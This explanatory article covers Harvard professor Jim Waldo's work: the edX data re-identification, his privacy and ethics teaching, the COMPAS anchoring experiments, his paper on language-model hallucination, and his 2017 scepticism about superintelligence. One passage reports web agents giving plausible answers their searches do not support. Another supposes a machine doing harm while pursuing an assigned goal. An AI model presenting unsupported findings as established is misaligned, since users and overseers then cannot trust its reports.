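### Three students on LinkedIn

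Both studies had concentrated on whether the altered data was still accurate. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, examined whether it protected the students. Cohen found that the edX team had checked each student's combination of courses and, separately, the personal details and forum posts within each course, but had not checked all of these together. Somebody who knew all the quasi-identifiers across the 16 courses could unambiguously pick out 9,125 students, about 1.9% of those in the release.

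Cohen then tried this in practice. People often list their edX certificates on LinkedIn, so Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to its recruiting tools and searched for 135 students whose records stood out. Three profiles matched. Cohen could not contact the students to confirm the matches, but was roughly 90–95% confident in them. The edX records showed that each of the three had also failed to complete a course, which a person might well prefer to leave off LinkedIn. Cohen reported the problem after finding the first student, and Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the data with a heavily redacted version.

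The edX case counts against two arguments that defenders of de-identification had made in response to earlier attacks of this kind. As Cohen reports, Khaled El Emam and colleagues argued that those attacks had succeeded against improperly de-identified data, and that there was no convincing evidence of failure where experts had followed existing standards. Others argued that such attacks took rare skill. But Harvard professors of computer science and statistics had overseen the edX work with guidance from the universities' lawyers, and the attack required little more than a subscription and some patient searching.

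Angiuli and colleagues had said plainly that they chose k = 5 to make sharing legal, and that it did not guarantee that nobody could identify a student. But the legal standard was itself supposed to prevent identification with reasonable certainty, and Cohen argued that the data had failed to meet it, though a defender could reply that three matches from 135 attempts is a low yield. Better bins would not have fixed this, because they address accuracy and the weakness was in what the team had checked. Cohen's result therefore strengthens the 2014 paper's case against relying on anonymity more than it supports the optimism of 2015.

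Differential privacy doesn't require guessing which details an attacker might know. But Cohen notes that its users must give up having one row for each real person, which is much of the appeal of de-identified data. Waldo returned to differential privacy in 2020, in a published discussion with Miguel Guevara, Damien Desfontaines and Terry Coatta that dblp lists as "Differential Privacy: The Pursuit of Protections by Default".

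## What does he teach and write about technology policy and AI?

Waldo teaches at Harvard's engineering school and is also a professor of technology policy at the Kennedy School, which trains people for government and public service. The Belfer Center lists his title as Professor of Policy, while the Shorenstein Center lists it as Professor of the Practice of Public Policy. Neither center gives a starting date, nor does his own biography on Harvard's website.

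That Harvard University biography links him to three of the Kennedy School's research centres. The Belfer Center studies international security and science policy, the Shorenstein Center studies media and politics, and the Carr Center works on human rights.

His policy writing includes three articles with Amy Robinson for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. "Technical Difficulties of Contact Tracing" (2020) is about the effort to find people who had been near someone with the coronavirus. "Did 2020 Break the Internet?" and "The Coronavirus Pandemic and Network Neutrality Implications", both from 2021, are about the pandemic and the internet. Network neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

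### The courses

Two of the three courses on Harvard University's 2026 list of Waldo's classes are about privacy. CS 105, "Privacy and Technology", and IGA 538, a Kennedy School course called "Technology, Privacy, and the Trans-National Nature of the Internet", both run every autumn. The third, CS 262, is an introduction to distributed computing that he teaches every other spring. Winthrop House, a Harvard residence where he belongs to the Senior Common Room, also lists the ethics of data science among his subjects.

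Waldo and six Harvard colleagues described CS 105 in an appendix to a paper on teaching ethics (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018, *Embedded EthiCS*). Students examine particular technologies and ask what each can do and whether it really threatens privacy. If it does, they consider whether to change the technology or the law. The course is meant for future lawyers and policymakers, who need to understand the technology, and for future engineers, who need to recognise when something they are about to build would create a privacy problem.

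Much of the work is practical. In one assignment, students mapped every surveillance camera on campus. In another, they chose a privacy-invading device from a science-fiction film and estimated how soon someone could build it. For their final projects, some students tried to identify people in supposedly de-identified public data sets. Cohen later showed that people in the de-identified edX data could be identified. Other students studied Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The course had room for 24 to 36 students, and 140 to 150 applied each time.

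Waldo teaches through case studies, some of them from Harvard. In *Hey Professor*, a student newspaper interview (Edelstein and Golub, 2017), he said his class had discussed the data that Harvard's course software collects. The data might reveal which students were at risk of failing or of mental health problems, and the class debated whether Harvard should use it for that. Waldo pointed out that Harvard has much stricter limits on such research than Google or Facebook do. Other cases came from the news. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the class spent a lot of time on what big data can predict. After the election, he walked in, wrote "WTF?" on the board, and made that the topic of the day's discussion.

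### Philosophers in computing classes

Student demand for the privacy course, and for a similar one on AI, led to a wider programme called Embedded EthiCS. The teachers of both courses had noticed that even students who cared about ethics easily forgot about it once they were absorbed in designing a system. One separate ethics course seemed unlikely to change this. Grosz and colleagues instead put short ethics modules into ordinary computing courses, so that students would meet ethical questions repeatedly and get into the habit of thinking about them.

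Each course gets a philosopher, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow. The philosopher and the professor choose a topic from the course that raises an ethical question, then prepare case studies for one or two classes and an assignment. The philosopher leads those classes.

In the machine learning course, for example, the philosopher described an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. Students discussed whether this was discrimination, which one theory defines as classifying people by race and another as keeping a disadvantaged group in its place, whatever the method. The students then had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

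The pilot ran for three semesters from spring 2017 and reached 14 courses. Surveys from nine of them produced these results:

| Statement | Students who agreed, lowest to highest class |
|---|---|
| The session was interesting | 80–100% |
| It helped me think more clearly about the moral issues | 60–100% |
| I would like to learn more about ethics in future computing courses | 73–100% |

The 60% came from the introductory AI course, where the module was about machines making moral decisions. The figures cover only students who responded, and Grosz and colleagues did not say how many did. They show that most of these students liked the sessions, but not that the sessions changed how anyone designs software. Grosz and colleagues acknowledged this, and wanted to follow students through their degrees and into their careers and to compare the programme with other ways of teaching ethics.

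They were more definite that, for a module to work, the professor should attend the session and the assignment should count towards the grade, because otherwise students treat the module as optional. Some philosophers worried that they did not know enough computing, but they needed less than they expected. Some computer scientists were reluctant to discuss ethics at all. Staffing was harder to solve. One philosopher could handle three or four courses a term, but the philosophy department needed its doctoral students for its own teaching, so the programme had to find money for postdoctoral fellows.

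### Do people make better use of an algorithm's advice?

In 2019 Waldo and Michelle Vaccaro published two experiments on what happens when an algorithm only advises and a person decides. They used COMPAS, software that many US state courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Defenders of such tools often say that a human decision-maker will catch the software's mistakes.

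For the first experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read the same 40 profiles of real people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. One group saw only the profiles, and 54.2% of its predictions were correct. A second group also saw the COMPAS scores and got 51.0% right. A third saw the scores with a warning about possible racial bias, modelled on wording that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had recommended, and got 53.5% right. None of these differences was statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, but seeing its scores did not significantly improve the participants' predictions.

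In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo lowered each defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. When participants gave their own risk scores for the same defendants, the first group averaged 3.88 and the second 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo put the difference at 42.3%, but the lower average is about 35% below the higher one. They attributed the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

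The scores influenced people in the second experiment but made no difference to accuracy in the first. These results are compatible because a person can raise a defendant's risk score without changing the yes-or-no prediction, and a prediction that does change can become wrong as easily as right.

The participants were not judges, and their answers had no legal consequences. Vaccaro and Waldo expected judges to behave similarly, and cited an earlier study in which judges rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave an average of eight months, compared with five for those who rolled a low one. That study makes it plausible that judges would behave similarly, but Vaccaro and Waldo's experiments did not test this. The experiments do give good reason to doubt that putting a person in charge is enough to correct a faulty algorithm.

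### Why language models make things up

Five years later, Waldo's training in philosophy of language became directly useful in *GPTs and Hallucination* (2024), which he wrote with Soline Boussard, then a master's student in data science at Harvard. They asked why language models hallucinate, that is, produce plausible text that is false, nonsensical or inconsistent with the request.

Waldo and Boussard started from how language models work. Training gives a model probabilities for the next word, and it answers by continuing the text in a likely way. Philosophers say that the sentence "Grass is green" is true because grass is green, but a language model produces it because "green" usually follows "grass is", regardless of the colour of grass. Waldo and Boussard therefore thought the real puzzle was "Why do they get anything right at all?"

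Waldo and Boussard argued that people mostly use language to describe the world, and usually try to do so accurately, so a language model's most likely continuation is often true. They compared this to crowdsourcing. Readers trust an answer on Wikipedia or Reddit because many people have argued about it and reached some agreement, without necessarily knowing whether any of them is an expert. A language model draws more widely, on everything people have written about the subject. But people also use language to mislead, argue and tell stories, and the models train on that too. Waldo and Boussard predicted that hallucinations would be most common where the training data contained no clear consensus because the subject was either obscure or controversial.

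Their explanation contains one error, though their argument does not depend on it. They roughly equated a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with the dimensions of the space in which the model represents words. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters but only 12,288 such dimensions.

To test the prediction, they gave five prompts to Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Gemini every week from 27 March to 29 April 2024. The prompts asked for:

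- two papers on ferroelectric polarisation, an obscure subject in materials science
- four uncommon quotations from Barack Obama
- an explanation of how Tolstoy and Dostoevsky inform Putin's justifications for invading Ukraine
- a three-word description of climate change
- an ending for the sentence "Israelis are ..."

The result was clearest for scientific papers. All four applications formatted their citations correctly, but the citations were rarely accurate. ChatGPT-3.5 at first named the authors as "John Doe" and "Jane Smith". ChatGPT-4 and Gemini often named scientists who really had worked together, but credited them with a paper they had not written. This is what one would expect from a system that continues text with likely words, since co-authors' names often appear together.

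The other prompts are harder to interpret. Both versions of ChatGPT quoted Obama accurately, even though they were prompted for uncommon quotations. Llama got many wrong, and Gemini usually referred the user to Google Search. In the one week when it did answer, one of its quotations came from the comedian Craig Ferguson.

Waldo and Boussard concluded that the results supported their hypothesis. The results support it for obscure subjects, but much less for controversial ones. The prompt "Israelis are ..." has no correct ending, and the applications handled polarising subjects with some care. Waldo and Boussard gave no error counts, and they used only obscure or controversial prompts, with no ordinary question for comparison. The developers were also modifying every application except Llama during the test.

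Later work has strengthened the point about obscure subjects. Furze (2026) explains in *What are AI hallucinations?* that a model is reliable on facts that its training data repeats often, but its answers about rare ones sound just as confident. Furze also describes a 2025 OpenAI paper in which Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that some hallucination is statistically inevitable even with perfectly clean training data. Waldo and Boussard had tied accuracy to the quantity and quality of the data, but if Kalai and colleagues are right, better data will reduce hallucination without eliminating it.

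The comparison with crowdsourcing also has a limit, because a crowd's false claim has to start with somebody who believed it or made it up. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Kennedy School journal on misinformation, treats hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation because they can arise without any human mistake or intention to deceive. The invented citations are an example, since they probably appeared nowhere in the training data.

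Many newer systems can search the web instead of relying on what they learned in training, but this has not removed the problem that Waldo and Boussard described. In *WebSuite*, Li and Waldo (2024) tested web agents, programs that use a language model to operate a browser, and traced each failure to a specific action. One agent, SeeAct, was good at clicking a link when that was the whole task, but never clicked the right search result in a shopping task. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) examines a failure that is harder to spot, in which agents complete a long search and give a plausible answer without fully supporting it from what they found.

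### Superintelligent machines

Waldo's published views on more powerful AI date from October 2017. He told Edelstein and Golub that the worry about machines becoming smarter than people was "overblown", and that such machines were just as likely to be benevolent or not to care about us.

He gave his reasons in a blog post the same month (Waldo, 2017, *Projection and Confession*). He doubted that machines come closer to thinking as they get better at tasks. Chess programs, for example, play very differently from people. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, he wrote that a submarine moves through water very well but that he would not call that swimming. Even if machines became conscious, he saw no reason to expect them to behave like us, because much of human behaviour comes from desires, such as those for food and reproduction, that have nothing to do with intelligence.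 He suspected that people who expect a superintelligent machine to destroy us or keep us as pets are confessing what they would do in its position.

This is a fair reply to anyone certain that such machines would be hostile, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. Waldo admitted that he did not know what would drive a superintelligent machine and that we might not understand much about it, which could just as well be grounds for concern. A machine also doesn't need consciousness or human desires to be dangerous, because it could do great harm by pursuing an assigned goal in a way its designers had not foreseen.

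Waldo was responding to advances in machine vision and the game of go, and he does not appear to have published anything on superintelligence since. After ChatGPT came out, though, he and Michael D. Smith, a Harvard engineering professor, answered questions from Harvard Online about its risks and benefits.
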